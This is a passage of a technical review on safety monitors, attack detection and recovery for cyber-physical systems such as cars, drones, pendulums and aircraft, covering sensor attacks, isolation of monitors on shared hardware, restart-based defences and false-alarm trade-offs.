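The result covers harmful motion whatever its cause, so a strong gust or a badly tuned controller triggers the same alarm as an attack. An attack that wastes fuel or slows the plant down without bringing it closer to the boundary may go undetected.

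However, the paper's definition of a harmful attack needs correcting. Garg and colleagues call an attack adversarial if it drives the plant out of the safe set whatever the secure inputs do. Their recovery theorem assumes that the secure inputs can always keep the plant in the safe set, so no attack fits the definition when the theorem applies. The proof above avoids this problem because it requires only that h is falling.

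The bound η is a more practical concern because it assumes that dh/dt changes gradually, but an attacker can make an input jump. The average r then still includes motion from before the jump, so the alarm can come up to τ seconds late. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is braking at 2 m/s², which keeps h constant, and the attacker suddenly applies full throttle, making the car accelerate at 1 m/s². If the monitor measures h ten times a second, h can fall by 3 metres before the next measurement. The detector therefore needs a margin for one measurement interval, just as a switching condition needs one for the control period.

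### A threshold that tightens

An alarm at h = 0 leaves no time to react. Garg and colleagues therefore start checking when h falls to a chosen value c. In the strip between h = c and h = 0, the detector raises an alarm if

r < −γ(t) + ητ/2, with γ(t) = αc e^(−α(t − t₀)),

where t₀ is the time at which the plant first enters the strip and α is a positive constant. At first h may fall quite fast, but the permitted rate shrinks towards zero. With c = 20 metres and α = 1 per second, the car's h may fall at up to 20 metres per second on entering the strip, at 7.4 after one second and at 1.0 after three, less the allowance for the estimation error.

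As long as there is no alarm, h falls no faster than γ(t). Adding up the permitted fall from t₀ onwards gives

c(1 − e^(−α(t − t₀))),

which is always less than c. The plant therefore cannot use up the whole strip without triggering an alarm. This argument also fills a gap in the published proof, which treats a plant in the strip as not moving outwards at all unless there is an alarm, although the threshold permits such motion.

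Both versions of the paper print the disturbance bound instead of α in the exponent of γ. This must be a misprint, because the permitted fall would then add up to more than c when the disturbance bound is small.

The threshold depends on the time since the plant first entered the strip, so it can become stricter than necessary. If the car waits at h = 10 metres for ten seconds, γ falls to about a millimetre per second, and even creeping forward triggers an alarm. Once γ is smaller than ητ/2, a stationary car also triggers an alarm. Replacing γ(t) with αh, as a correcting filter does, would avoid most of these alarms and still keep h above zero.

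### When the disturbance bound is not zero

Garg and colleagues also allow for an unknown disturbance of size up to ξ. Following the robust barrier condition, they take the worst rate it could cause to be the modelled rate of h minus Lξ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of h. They state that r differs from this worst rate by at most ητ/2.

That is correct only for ξ = 0. The measurements reflect the actual disturbance, which can change the modelled rate by anything from −Lξ to +Lξ, so the true rate can be up to 2Lξ higher than the worst-case rate. If an attack pushes the car towards the wall while an uphill slope holds it back, the worst-case rate may be negative although h is not falling. The detector can then fail to raise an alarm, contrary to the lemma. The later conference version, *Control Barrier Function-Based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees*, contains the same step.

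The error does not affect the more useful guarantee. When the slope ends and h starts to fall at the boundary, r drops below ητ/2 and the alarm follows. A designer who wants a warning even while the disturbance is helping can raise the threshold to ητ/2 + 2Lξ, but this can cause many unnecessary alarms. For the car at 20 m/s and slopes that change its acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s², the extra term is 10 m/s, using the gradient of h at that speed, so any car on the boundary whose h is rising more slowly than that would trigger an alarm. For most plants, it is better to keep the published threshold and guarantee detection when h actually falls.

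### Recovering with the secure inputs

The recovery theorem depends mainly on the assumption that, everywhere in the strip, the secure inputs can keep h from falling under any attack and any permitted disturbance. The car's brakes are just strong enough for this on a level road. If a downhill slope reduces the deceleration by another 0.5 m/s², the car needs a distance of v²/3 to stop, or 133 metres at 20 m/s. If the attacker can also take over the brakes, no secure input is left and the method offers no protection.

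The recovery law solves a quadratic program, as a correcting filter does. It chooses a small secure input that satisfies the barrier condition even if the vulnerable inputs take their worst values, so it does not require knowledge of the attacker's actions.

Garg and colleagues assume that the maximum length of an attack is known and keep the recovery law active for that long after each alarm, rather than detecting when the attack ends. If an attack lasts longer, the system returns to the normal law while the attacker still controls the vulnerable inputs, and safety then depends on another timely alarm. Each late alarm can use up some of the reserve. The car regains reserve under full braking when the throttle is free, but not while the attacker holds the car at full throttle.

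The first version of the paper describes how to relax the requirement on the secure inputs if there is only one attack. The recovery law may then let h fall slowly, as long as the total fall over the longest attack stays within the reserve. For example, with a reserve of 10 metres and an attack of at most two seconds, h could fall at up to 5 metres per second.

### The quadrotor study

Garg and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a 4.5-kilogram quadrotor. The drone had to climb from 0.2 to 5 metres and hover there without tilting more than 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees. One of its four motors was vulnerable to attacks, which lasted up to 0.934 seconds with at least 2.238 seconds between them. The monitor estimated the rates from measurements taken a millisecond apart. Because only three motors were reliable, the recovery law maintained the drone's height and limited its tilt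 but did not control its heading.

The drone crashed without the detector, but with it stayed near 5 metres and within its tilt limits. The detector reacted to some attacks immediately and to others after a delay, and it did not react to several that did not endanger the drone.

The study also tested the always-defensive design from *Sampling based Computation of Viability Domain to Prevent Safety Violations by Attackers*, which assumes at all times that the vulnerable motor is under attack. With this design, the aircraft crashed even when there was no attack. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that the design is too conservative, but the first version of their paper adds that the starting state did not meet the design's requirements, an explanation the conference version omits. The crash therefore shows that the older method did not apply to this take-off, and is little evidence of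 how it performs where it does apply.

The quadrotor's barrier functions do not meet the assumptions of the recovery theorem either. The function for height is h = z − 0.02, where z is the height in metres. Its rate of change is the drone's vertical speed, which no motor can change instantly, so the secure motors cannot immediately stop h from falling when an alarm sounds. The gap alone failed as the car's barrier function for the same reason.

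With the published value of c, 0.0225, the strip for height covers only 2 to 4.25 centimetres above the ground. A drone falling at 1 m/s needs about 3.4 centimetres to stop even with all four motors at full thrust, more than the strip's width. The first version also reports an alarm from the height function ten seconds into the flight, when the drone should have been far above this strip, so the simulation probably used a different value. The simulated recovery is encouraging, but the proof does not explain why it worked. A barrier function that includes the stopping distance, like the car's, would be a better basis for a proof.

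In *Safety-Critical Control for Nonlinear Affine Systems with Robustness and Attack Recovery*, Kim, Cho and colleagues also combined an attack detector with a barrier-based filter on a simulated quadrotor. When an attacker took over one motor, the filter cut another motor's thrust to zero to limit the tilt, and the drone recovered.

### False measurements

Sensor attacks are harder to handle because they corrupt h itself. If an attacker adds 20 metres to the car's measured gap, the monitor computes an h that is 20 metres too large. The constant offset cancels out in r, so the measured rate looks normal. In 2022, Garg and colleagues called provable safety under sensor attacks an open problem. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) notes that the Simplex architecture protects against faulty controllers and firmware but does not address sensor spoofing.

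The usual margins for sensor error do not help, because an attacker can choose an error of any size. The monitor therefore needs redundant sensors. If the car's two gap sensors report 40 and 60 metres, the monitor cannot identify which reading is false. With a third sensor it can, provided at most one of the three is compromised.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, turns this intuition into an exact condition for linear plants. Suppose an attacker can falsify up to q measurement channels, and that the measurements are otherwise free of noise. A plant is 2q-sparse observable if the remaining channels still determine its state after any 2q of them are removed. The monitor can then always work out the true state, and the ordinary safety proof applies. If the condition fails, some measurements fit both a safe and an unsafe state. No monitor can then guarantee safety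 without sometimes interrupting the untrusted controller unnecessarily. (This second half of the result also assumes that the untrusted controller can drive the plant into the unsafe state.)

Two things make the condition easier to meet. First, the monitor needs to determine only the part of the state that safety depends on. In a simulated mobile network of six cells, the monitor could tolerate one false channel if it had to determine the load in every cell, two if only one cell's load mattered for safety, and three if only the total load did. Second, some sensors may be out of the attacker's reach. If these alone determine the state, all the others can be false at once. In the same simulation, three trusted counters raised the number of tolerable false channels from two to six.

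When the measurements remain ambiguous, Al-Eryani recommends that the monitor keep every state that fits them and switch to the fallback if any of these states is too close to the limit. Simulations of one attack compared this rule with others. A load above 1 was unsafe:

| How the monitor treats ambiguous measurements | Highest load | Switch to the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the state that the attacker prefers | 52.9 | never |
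| Fits one state by least squares | 0.770 | step 14 |
| Switches as soon as they are ambiguous | 0.228 | step 5 |
| Considers every possible state | 0.580 | step 13 |
| Considers every possible state, but as of several steps ago | 18.5 | step 18 |

The last monitor failed because it estimated the plant's earlier state from a series of measurements and did not calculate how far the plant had moved since. The least-squares monitor kept the plant safe in this run but does not guarantee safety. Even the recommended monitor lets an attacker force a switch to the fallback controller by driving the plant towards the limit, so the plant stays safe but loses the benefit of the untrusted controller. With measurement noise, safety also depends on the monitor not discarding the true state by mistake, and the monitor can make that mistake unlikely but cannot rule it out.

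### Filters that consider several possible states

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) uses a correcting filter to apply the same principle to a drone. The filter receives two copies of the position and velocity measurements along two axes, and assumes that at most one of these eight measurements is false. In each period, it leaves out one measurement at a time and checks which states fit the recent values of the others. It then corrects the proposed input so that the barrier condition holds for every state that fits, with a margin for noise. The method builds on *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024), which gives conditions under which a safe set chosen in advance withstands all possible sensor attacks.

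In tests, a real drone had to stay within 3 metres of the centre along each axis. The attack altered one position reading by replacing it with a constant, adding noise, multiplying it by 0.25 or shifting it by 1.5 metres. With an ordinary filter, the drone left the permitted area under every attack except the added noise. After the secure filter took over, the drone returned and stayed inside.

The effect on performance depended on the attack. A constant reading contradicts the velocity sensors when the drone moves, so the filter can soon discard it. A shifted reading changes exactly as the true position does, so the filter can't rule it out and has to keep both possible positions inside the area. This keeps the drone about 1.5 metres from the fence on one side, where Tan and colleagues observed more cautious flight.

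In these tests the second set of measurements was a software copy of the first, so the two sets agreed perfectly until the attack. Two real sets of sensors would differ slightly, which would make false data harder to identify. The guarantee also requires the filter to always find an input that is safe for every possible state. When it found none, the drone received a command to stop, and no proof covers that fallback.

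*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) uses several Kalman filters to estimate the state from noisy measurements. Each filter leaves out the sensors that one possible attack would affect. If no control input is safe for all the estimates, additional filters, one for each pair of possible attacks, help to decide which estimates to trust. Five possible attacks require five filters and ten additional ones.

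The monitor can also try to identify which sensors are compromised. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a method that keeps a probability for each combination of compromised sensors, updates it after each alarm, and stops using the sensors it identifies as compromised. If two combinations fit the data equally well, the method chooses an input for which their predictions differ. In a Simplex system, this test input would have to pass the switching condition like any other.

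### Missing measurements

In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker blocks measurements instead of falsifying them. This is easier to handle because the monitor can detect that a signal is missing. Leudo, Garg and colleagues, in *An Observer-based Switching Algorithm for Safety under Sensor Denial-of-Service Attacks*, use an observer, a running simulation of the plant that is continually corrected with measurements. During an attack, the algorithm switches to an observer that uses only the secure sensors. The estimation error may grow during the attack, but it shrinks when the other sensors return. If it shrinks more than it grows in every cycle, the error stays bounded, and the designer can allow for it by reducing the safe set by a fixed margin.

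In the simulated example, an attacker blocked the position sensor for up to 1.6 seconds at a time, with as little as 0.047 seconds between attacks. The error was at most 0.55 at the start and could grow to 1.46, and the plant had to start at least 2.01 inside the boundary. In the printed equations, position changes only with velocity, but the published error bounds are for a less stable plant, whose position also grows on its own by half its value per second. The error would grow much more slowly for a plant like the car. If a car loses its gap sensor for 1.6 seconds and its speed is known to within 0.2 m/s, the error in its estimated gap grows by at most 0.32 metres.

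Leudo and colleagues assume that the monitor knows exactly when each attack starts and ends, that the model is correct and that the secure sensors have no noise. They leave relaxing these assumptions to future work.

### Attacks on the network between controller and plant

Many plants receive their commands over a network, where an attacker may falsify both the commands and the measurements. *A Data-Driven Approach To Preserve Safety and Reference Tracking* (Attar and Lucia, 2024) places a safety check and an emergency controller next to the plant, where they read the state directly. The check computes every state that a received command could lead to in one step. If the command exceeds the input limits or one of these states lies outside the permitted region, the emergency controller takes over. It stays in control until it has steered the plant to a small region around one of several resting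 points, chosen by distance.

At the other end of the network, an anomaly detector checks for false measurements. After an alarm, a supervisor takes the last measurement that is reliable given the detector's delay and predicts which states the plant could be in now. The remote controller can then continue with this prediction, which preserves more performance than disconnecting the controller after every alarm. The designer does not need a model of the plant in advance, because the method computes the set of all linear models that fit recorded data. Attar and Lucia demonstrated the method in a simulation. It does not protect against an attack on the sensors at the plant, because the local check depends on them.

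In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle, each with a separate safety board. The drones' boards blocked commands when an obstacle came within 10 metres and allowed them again once it was more than 12 metres away. A drone flying at 5 m/s needed about 4 metres to stop, so the 10-metre threshold left room to brake. The boards prevented every collision that a forged mission or compromised control software would have caused, as long as the attacker could not bypass them. Sheldon (2026) proposes a supervisor for microgrids that uses barrier functions against slow drift attacks and includes network delays in its safety constraints.

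All these designs need some component that the attacker cannot control. Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks*, reduce this need for plants that move between a finite number of states, such as a manufacturing line. Their recovery method leads the plant into a region where the vulnerable actuators have no effect, along a path on which the attacker cannot interfere again, so the fallback controller does not have to be immune to attack. A comparable recovery in a car would be to roll to a stop with the engine off, so that the throttle has no effect. The method still requires immediate detection of the attack, some secure actuators to keep the plant safe until it reaches the region, and the existence of such a region and a path to it.

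## Keeping the monitor and fallback out of an attacker's reach

The safety theorem assumes that the monitor runs on time and that nobody has altered it. If the monitor shares a program with the untrusted controller, an attacker who breaks into that program can change the switching threshold or send commands straight to the motors. Neural networks increase this risk because they usually run on large software frameworks and operating systems such as Linux, which give an attacker many ways to break in.

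The designer has to keep untrusted software away from

- the code and memory of the monitor and the fallback, including stored numbers such as the coefficients of h;
- their processor time, which other software can also reduce indirectly by crowding a shared cache or memory bus;
- the actuators, which must accept commands only from the monitor;
- the sensor data on their way to the monitor.

Separate computers achieve most of this, but they add weight and use more power. Recent designs therefore divide a single chip.

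### Two domains on one chip

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, separate the two controllers with a type-1 hypervisor, which is software that runs directly on the hardware and lets several operating systems share it. The neural network runs under Linux in one domain. The monitor and fallback run in the other, which also reads the safety sensors and drives the motors.

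The hypervisor, called CLARE, gives each domain its own processor cores, memory and devices. It can also divide the cache and reserve memory bandwidth, so a busy network does not slow down the monitor. The domains exchange data only through dedicated channels. Three of the paper's seven authors hold shares in the company that makes CLARE.

The first plant was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm and has to stay upright. The barrier function is h = 1 − xᵀPx, where x contains the two angles and their rates of change, and P is a fixed matrix. The fallback takes over when h reaches zero and returns control to the network when h rises to 0.9. It also takes over when the network's output is late, so a crash in the Linux domain triggers a switch. In the reported test, a strong push disturbed the rod and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor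 switched to the fallback, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control.

Nesti and colleagues timed each step 10,000 times:

| Step | Shortest time (µs) | Longest time (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 0.79 | 2.39 |
| Reading the network's output | 1.69 | 3.18 |
| Computing xᵀPx | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Choosing the controller | 0.11 | 3.12 |
| Sending the state to the network | 1.70 | 3.69 |
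| Round trip, including the network's computation | 289 | 3,976 |

The first five steps take at most 13 microseconds of a 4,000-microsecond control period. The slowest round trip left only 24 microseconds to spare, and 10,000 periods last only 40 seconds, so a longer run could well include late answers. These would reduce performance but not safety, because the monitor checks for them.

A more serious weakness is that the switching condition tests only the current state, with no margin, so one bad input could carry the pendulum out of the safe set before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee against this requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left the prediction out because time and computing resources were limited, their safe set is cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Limited time is a weak reason, because predicting the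 next state with a linearised model takes 20 multiplications, as many as computing xᵀPx, which took less than half a microsecond.

The second plant was a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s, driving through a 20-metre corridor with two turns. Every 100 milliseconds, the trusted domain reduces the data from a laser scanner to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side. The fallback limits the rover to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and to 1 m/s when the rover gets closer, and at a still shorter distance it stops the rover until an operator releases it. The researchers chose these threshold distances by experiment because the wheels slip on the floor, so the design has no barrier function and no proof of safety.

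When the untrusted controller drove the rover at a wall near top speed, these limits slowed and stopped it in time. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the fallback commanded a stop within one scan. Over 99% of 10,000 communication round trips between the domains took 10 microseconds or less, and the whole cycle met its 100-millisecond deadline in all 3,000 measured runs.

In a simulated attack, an outside user doubled the network's speed commands through an internet connection. The rover swerved more and the fallback limited its speed several times, but the rover still reached the end of the corridor. The attacker only changed a number that the untrusted domain was built to accept, and Nesti and colleagues write that this may not be a proper cyberattack. The experiment therefore tests the speed limits but not the isolation, because nobody tried to break out of that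 domain or deprive the monitor of memory bandwidth.

The attack also removed an assumption behind those limits. The researchers had kept the distances at the sides short to avoid needless stops in a corridor two metres wide, and partly because the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s. The attack raised that maximum to 2 m/s. A safety margin must not depend on a property of the untrusted controller, because an attacker can change it.

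The rover was also much harder to build than the pendulum. Its trusted domain runs a reduced version of Linux and the robot software ROS 2, which provide the drivers for the scanner and motors. Nesti and colleagues report that ROS 2 behaved unexpectedly and that they needed several attempts to get the link between the domains working properly. The hypervisor protects this software from the other domain but not from its own bugs. The pendulum's trusted domain, which runs a small real-time operating system on one core, is closer to the small trusted base that the Simplex design requires.

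### A check in the processor's trusted enclave

Small control units may not have room for two operating systems. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ARM TrustZone, which gives a processor a secure and a normal state. Software in the normal state cannot access secure memory and can enter the secure state only at fixed entry points. The designer can also reserve devices, such as a motor output, for the secure state.

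CyFence keeps the controller in the normal state and puts only the stored inputs and parameters, the output check, and the recovery in the secure state. Moving the whole controller there would make the trusted part harder to verify, and every software update would have to write to secure memory, which would give attackers another way in. In case an attacker prevents the check from running, CyFence also starts the recovery when the controller misses its deadline. This works only if the attacker cannot stop the timer.

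The example is an anti-lock braking system, which has to keep wheel slip close to 0.12. Slip is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. The check does not use a barrier function. It compares the slip with the expected behaviour of the control loop and raises an alarm when the slip leaves the range

0.12 ± e^(−ωξt),

where ω and ξ describe the loop's speed and damping. At t = 0 this range includes every possible slip, so the check cannot detect anything at first. In simulations, it took between 0.18 and 0.88 seconds to detect attacks. An unmodified second controller then took over. The table shows the distance a car needed to slow from 35 to 5 m/s when an attacker changed the target slip:

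| Target slip | Without CyFence (m) | With CyFence (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (no attack) | 62.87 | 62.87 |
| 0.1 | 63.63 | 63.56 |
| 0.5 | 71.87 | 64.20 |
| 0.9 | 90.68 | 63.87 |

The strongest attack added 28 metres without the check and one metre with it. With the check, the moderate attack did slightly more damage than the strongest one because it took longer to detect.

Longari and colleagues measured the overhead on a real processor. Entering and leaving the secure state takes 12 microseconds. With a standard mathematics library, the check takes another 490 microseconds, for a total of 502, or about 10% of the 5-millisecond control period. Using a table of stored values cuts the check to 15 microseconds and the total to 27, or about 0.5% of the period. They call both totals negligible, but a tenth of the period may be too much for a processor that is already busy.

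The same enclave could hold a barrier-based monitor. For the car approaching the wall, computing h = d − v²/10 takes only a few operations. But an enclave cannot correct false data from outside, and CyFence trusts the messages from external sensors on the car's network.

### Controllers that crash under attack

A flaw in the hypervisor or the monitor itself could still let an attacker in. Restart-based designs allow for this by limiting how long the attacker stays.

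Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues (2024), in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, divide a software attack into two stages: diverting the program from its intended path, then making it run the attacker's commands. If the first stage succeeds and the second fails, the program usually crashes. Randomizing the program's memory layout makes a crash more likely because an attack written for one layout fails on another. The crash then serves as an alarm that requires no knowledge of the attack.

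Mertoguno, Craven and colleagues (2019) built the BFT++ design on this idea in *A physics-based strategy for cyber resilience of CPS*. The name stands for "Byzantine fault tolerant++", and a Byzantine fault is one in which a component may do anything. The design makes controllers deliberately brittle so that disruptions end before the plant has moved far. It can rely on the plant's inertia because electronics are much faster than machinery. A large tanker, for example, takes minutes to change direction.

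*An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues, 2022) describes how BFT++ recovers from a malicious input. BFT++ runs several controllers, including a backup whose inputs are delayed by a buffer. When a malicious input crashes the other controllers, the system empties the buffer before that input reaches the backup, then restores the others from the backup. In practical implementations the crash comes within two control periods, so the buffer has to delay inputs for longer than that. Plants with only one controller have to reboot it from a clean copy, which usually takes longer.

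### How long the car can go without control

For the plant to survive a reboot, the barrier function h must be larger at the time of the crash than the most it can fall before the controller works again. If h falls at a rate of at most r in that time, the reboot can last up to h/r seconds.

Suppose the car approaches the wall at 20 m/s, and its controller takes 0.5 seconds to reboot. If the car coasts meanwhile, the gap shrinks by 10 metres and the stopping distance stays the same, so h must be at least 10 metres at the crash. If the throttle stays fully open, the car also speeds up, and h falls by

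1.6 × (20 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5²/2) = 16.6 metres.

The necessary reserve at 20 m/s depends on the reboot time as follows:

| Reboot time (s) | Reserve if the car coasts (m) | Reserve if the throttle stays open (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 16.6 |
| 2 | 40 | 73.6 |

The first row is realistic for some hardware. Niu, Sahabandu and colleagues, in *Verifying Safety for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems via Reactive Software Restart*, cite an engine control unit that restarts in about 20 milliseconds, although other systems take seconds.

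The actuators' behavior without commands can matter more than the reboot time. If the brakes apply fully whenever commands stop, h stays constant and the reboot can take any amount of time. The same is true if the monitor and the fallback run in a separate domain and only the untrusted controller restarts. CLARE can shut down a domain and restore it from a trusted backup, but Nesti and colleagues leave combining this feature with attack detection to future work.

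The attacker also controls the car between the break-in and the software crash. If this interval lasts a tenth of a second at full throttle, h falls by 3.22 metres and the speed rises to 20.3 m/s. Coasting through the reboot then lowers h by another 10.15 metres. The car therefore needs h ≥ 13.4 m when the attacker gets in, which means a gap of 53.4 metres at 20 m/s.

### A guarantee for repeated attacks

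Niu and colleagues extend this calculation to attacks that keep coming. They assume that the attacker is in control for at most φ seconds before each crash, that the reboot takes at most η seconds, and that the next break-in takes at least τ seconds after that. They then look for two reserves, c₁ and c₂, such that

- h falls no faster than c₂/φ while the attacker is in control;
- h falls no faster than c₁/η during the reboot;
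- the clean controller raises h at a rate of at least (c₁ + c₂)/τ whenever h is below c₁ + c₂, and keeps it above that level afterwards.

If h is at least c₁ + c₂ at the break-in, it is at least c₁ at the crash and at least zero after the reboot. The clean controller then restores the full reserve of c₁ + c₂ before the next break-in, so the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Sum-of-squares optimisation can find suitable reserves and times for polynomial plants.

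In the first simulated example, a warehouse had to stay between 20 and 30 °C, with h = (30 − x)(x − 20) for a room temperature x. The calculation allowed about 40 seconds of attack and 40 seconds of reboot, followed by at least 80 seconds of normal control (the paper gives no unit, but the times appear to be in seconds). The temperature had to be between 20.88 and 29.12 °C at each break-in, and it stayed between 20 and 30 °C throughout the simulation. However, the printed equation has the wrong sign for heat loss, so under that equation cold air outside warms the room. The calculation would need to be repeated with the correct sign before these times are used.

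The second example is a nonlinear plant with two states. The published times are 8 units under attack, 8.4 for the reboot and 16.9 under the clean controller, and the simulation again showed no violation. But under the printed equations with no input, the state goes from the simulation's starting point to infinity in about 0.92 time units. Since h increases along almost all of that path, it gives no warning. A restart guarantee therefore also needs a bounded safe set, because otherwise the state can grow without bound while h is still positive.

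A rebooted controller also needs the plant's current state. Niu and colleagues save earlier state estimates in a buffer that survives the restart, and the controller then loads the last estimate from before the attacker could have broken in. This saves time, but in the car example the estimate would be 0.6 seconds old and would overstate the gap by about 12 metres. Before acting, the controller has to calculate how much the state could have changed since then or take a new measurement.

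### The Boeing 747 simulation

Some plants can leave their normal range briefly without serious harm. Niu and colleagues therefore also allow a damage budget, which limits the total damage from an excursion, measured by its size and duration. They simulated a Boeing 747 whose yaw rate, the speed at which its nose turns left or right, should stay within 0.025 for passenger comfort. The controller ran 20 times a second, and the budget for each attack was 0.02.

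With a BFT++ backup, each attack and recovery took four control periods. The aircraft exceeded the limit for a few periods at a cost of 0.0038. With a single controller that had to reboot, recovery took six periods in all and the cost was 0.0104. Both costs are within the budget, but the cost with the backup was almost two thirds lower.

The proven bound is much weaker than these results. The optimised bound has no reserve inside the normal range and allows h to fall to −0.4. Since h = 0.025² minus the square of the yaw rate, the yaw rate can reach 0.63, about 25 times the comfort limit. The guarantee also requires at least 0.36 seconds between attacks with the backup and 0.48 seconds without it.

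For comparison, the study includes a Simplex design whose fallback takes over only after the yaw rate has passed the limit. A monitor with a proper margin would switch earlier, so the fact that the yaw rate exceeded the limit in that simulation is not evidence against Simplex.

### What restarts cannot fix

A clean copy contains the same flaws as the program that crashed. If the attacker can exploit one of them again after each reboot, the plant stays safe only when it recovers enough between attacks. The car cannot meet the third condition of Niu and colleagues, because braking keeps h constant but never raises it.

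Suppose the attacker needs one second to break in again, and the car brakes fully during that second. Each attack again consists of a tenth of a second at full throttle and half a second of coasting. Starting from 20 m/s, the car goes through five attacks before it stops, and they use up 36 metres of reserve instead of 13.4. Once it has stopped, every further attack moves it another 17 centimetres towards the wall, so no finite reserve is enough if the attacks continue forever. If the attacker needs less than 0.06 seconds to break in again, the car does not slow down.

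The designer can add a parking brake that software cannot release, or have the clean controller back the car away from the wall. The designer can also disconnect the vulnerable network interface for a while after each restart, which guarantees some time without attacks. The system can change its memory layout or keys at each restart, so the attacker has to adapt.

Some attacks never cause a crash, and only a restart on a timer removes them. Fu, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection*, rotate several controllers so that a freshly restarted one is ready at every switch. If a restart takes 0.5 seconds, two controllers would each run for 0.5 seconds per turn, while six could switch every 0.1 seconds, leaving an attacker less time to take over the active controller.

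If an anomaly detector raises an alarm, the system sends a preset command until the next change. Fu and colleagues tested the method in simulations, including one of a generator connected to a power grid. They proved that the average squared size of the state stays bounded under certain conditions. This bound is weaker than a barrier guarantee because the plant could still break a safety rule in a particular run. The method also assumes that the attacker cannot reach the switching mechanism or falsify the sensors' signals on their way to the controllers.

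Restarting the controller also does not help if the attacker has replaced the copy it reboots from. Mertoguno and colleagues note that BFT++ protects against malicious inputs that exploit software flaws, but not against someone who reprograms the controller from a maintenance laptop, as in the Stuxnet attack. They recommend requiring several forms of authentication for such updates and allowing them only in a separate maintenance mode. For example, nobody should be able to reprogram a ship's controller while the ship is under way.

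## False alarms, missed dangers and operators' trust

When operators switch off a monitor, the reason is usually false alarms. A monitor that is switched off protects nobody, even if it satisfies its safety theorem and runs on hardware that no attacker can reach.

A false alarm is a switch to the fallback when no safety violation was coming, and a missed detection is a failure to switch when one was. How much of each is acceptable depends on the consequences. Hobbs and colleagues compare fighter aircraft with lifts. A needless stop only makes lift passengers take the stairs, but a door that closes on someone harms them, so designers accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. In a fighter, a needless recovery interrupts the mission, so the acceptable rate of false alarms is very low.

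False alarms are hard to count, because after a switch nobody can observe what the untrusted controller would have done next. With a fixed margin, the monitor of the car approaching the wall switches because full throttle could make a crash unavoidable, although the controller may have been about to brake. Hobbs and colleagues therefore suggest quantities that engineers can measure directly:

- the time that the fallback spends in control;
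- the size of the change to the input;
- how close to the boundary the monitor acts;
- the volume of the safe set.

Comparing monitors by time spent under the fallback is fair only if they supervise the same untrusted controller, because a worse controller triggers more switches. The volume of the safe set can also be misleading, because a designer who overestimates a car's brakes will compute a larger set but make the car more dangerous.

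### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose, for illustration, that a real danger arises once in 100,000 hours of operation, and that the monitor catches 98% of dangers and raises one false alarm per 10,000 hours. In a million hours, it would on average catch 9.8 of 10 dangers and raise 100 false alarms. Only about 9% of its activations (9.8 of 109.8) would be responses to a real danger.

Better detection hardly changes this share, but fewer false alarms do:

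| Monitor | Share of activations that are real |
|---|---|
| As described | 8.9% |
| Catches every danger | 9.1% |
| One false alarm per 100,000 hours | 49% |
| One false alarm per million hours | 91% |

One false alarm in 10,000 hours is a strict target. To meet it, a monitor that decides ten times a second can raise only one false alarm in 360 million decisions.

An operator who has seen ten needless interventions for every useful one has a reason to turn the monitor off. A less sensitive monitor can therefore save more lives if operators leave it on more of the time. If one design catches 98% of dangers and another catches 90%, the second catches more overall when operators always leave it on but switch the first off more than about 8% of the time.

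### What Auto GCAS predicts and how it recovers

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the best-documented case of engineers designing around this problem. It is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, which account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.

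In the Simplex architecture's terms, the pilot is the untrusted controller, and the fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system continuously predicts the path this recovery would take from the aircraft's current state and compares it with a digital terrain map raised by a safety buffer. If the path meets the raised terrain, the system takes over, and it returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

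Auto GCAS compares a simulated path with terrain instead of evaluating an explicit barrier function, so its safe set is implicit. This lets the same software work over any mapped landscape, whereas a formula for h would have to describe every mountain. The drawback is that the system depends on its data. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* notes that it relies on GPS and the terrain database.

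The May 2016 rescue shows why Auto GCAS acts instead of only warning the pilot. As a student's F-16 dived, his instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" at 12,500 feet and again at 11,000. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" at about the same height, but the student was unconscious and responded to neither. The instructor shouted a third time at 9,000 feet, just as Auto GCAS began the recovery. According to Lockheed Martin, the student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

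### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

The developers ranked the system's requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

"Do no harm" covers cases where the recovery itself could be dangerous. The system must not start a pull-up during refuelling, at low speed, or when the nose is already too high relative to the airflow. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery and to start one by hand. "Do not interfere" forbids activation during landings and gives the pilot an off switch and a choice of two protection levels. The normal mode has buffers that suit most flying, while the minimum mode shrinks them for low-level flight, which reduces protection somewhat.

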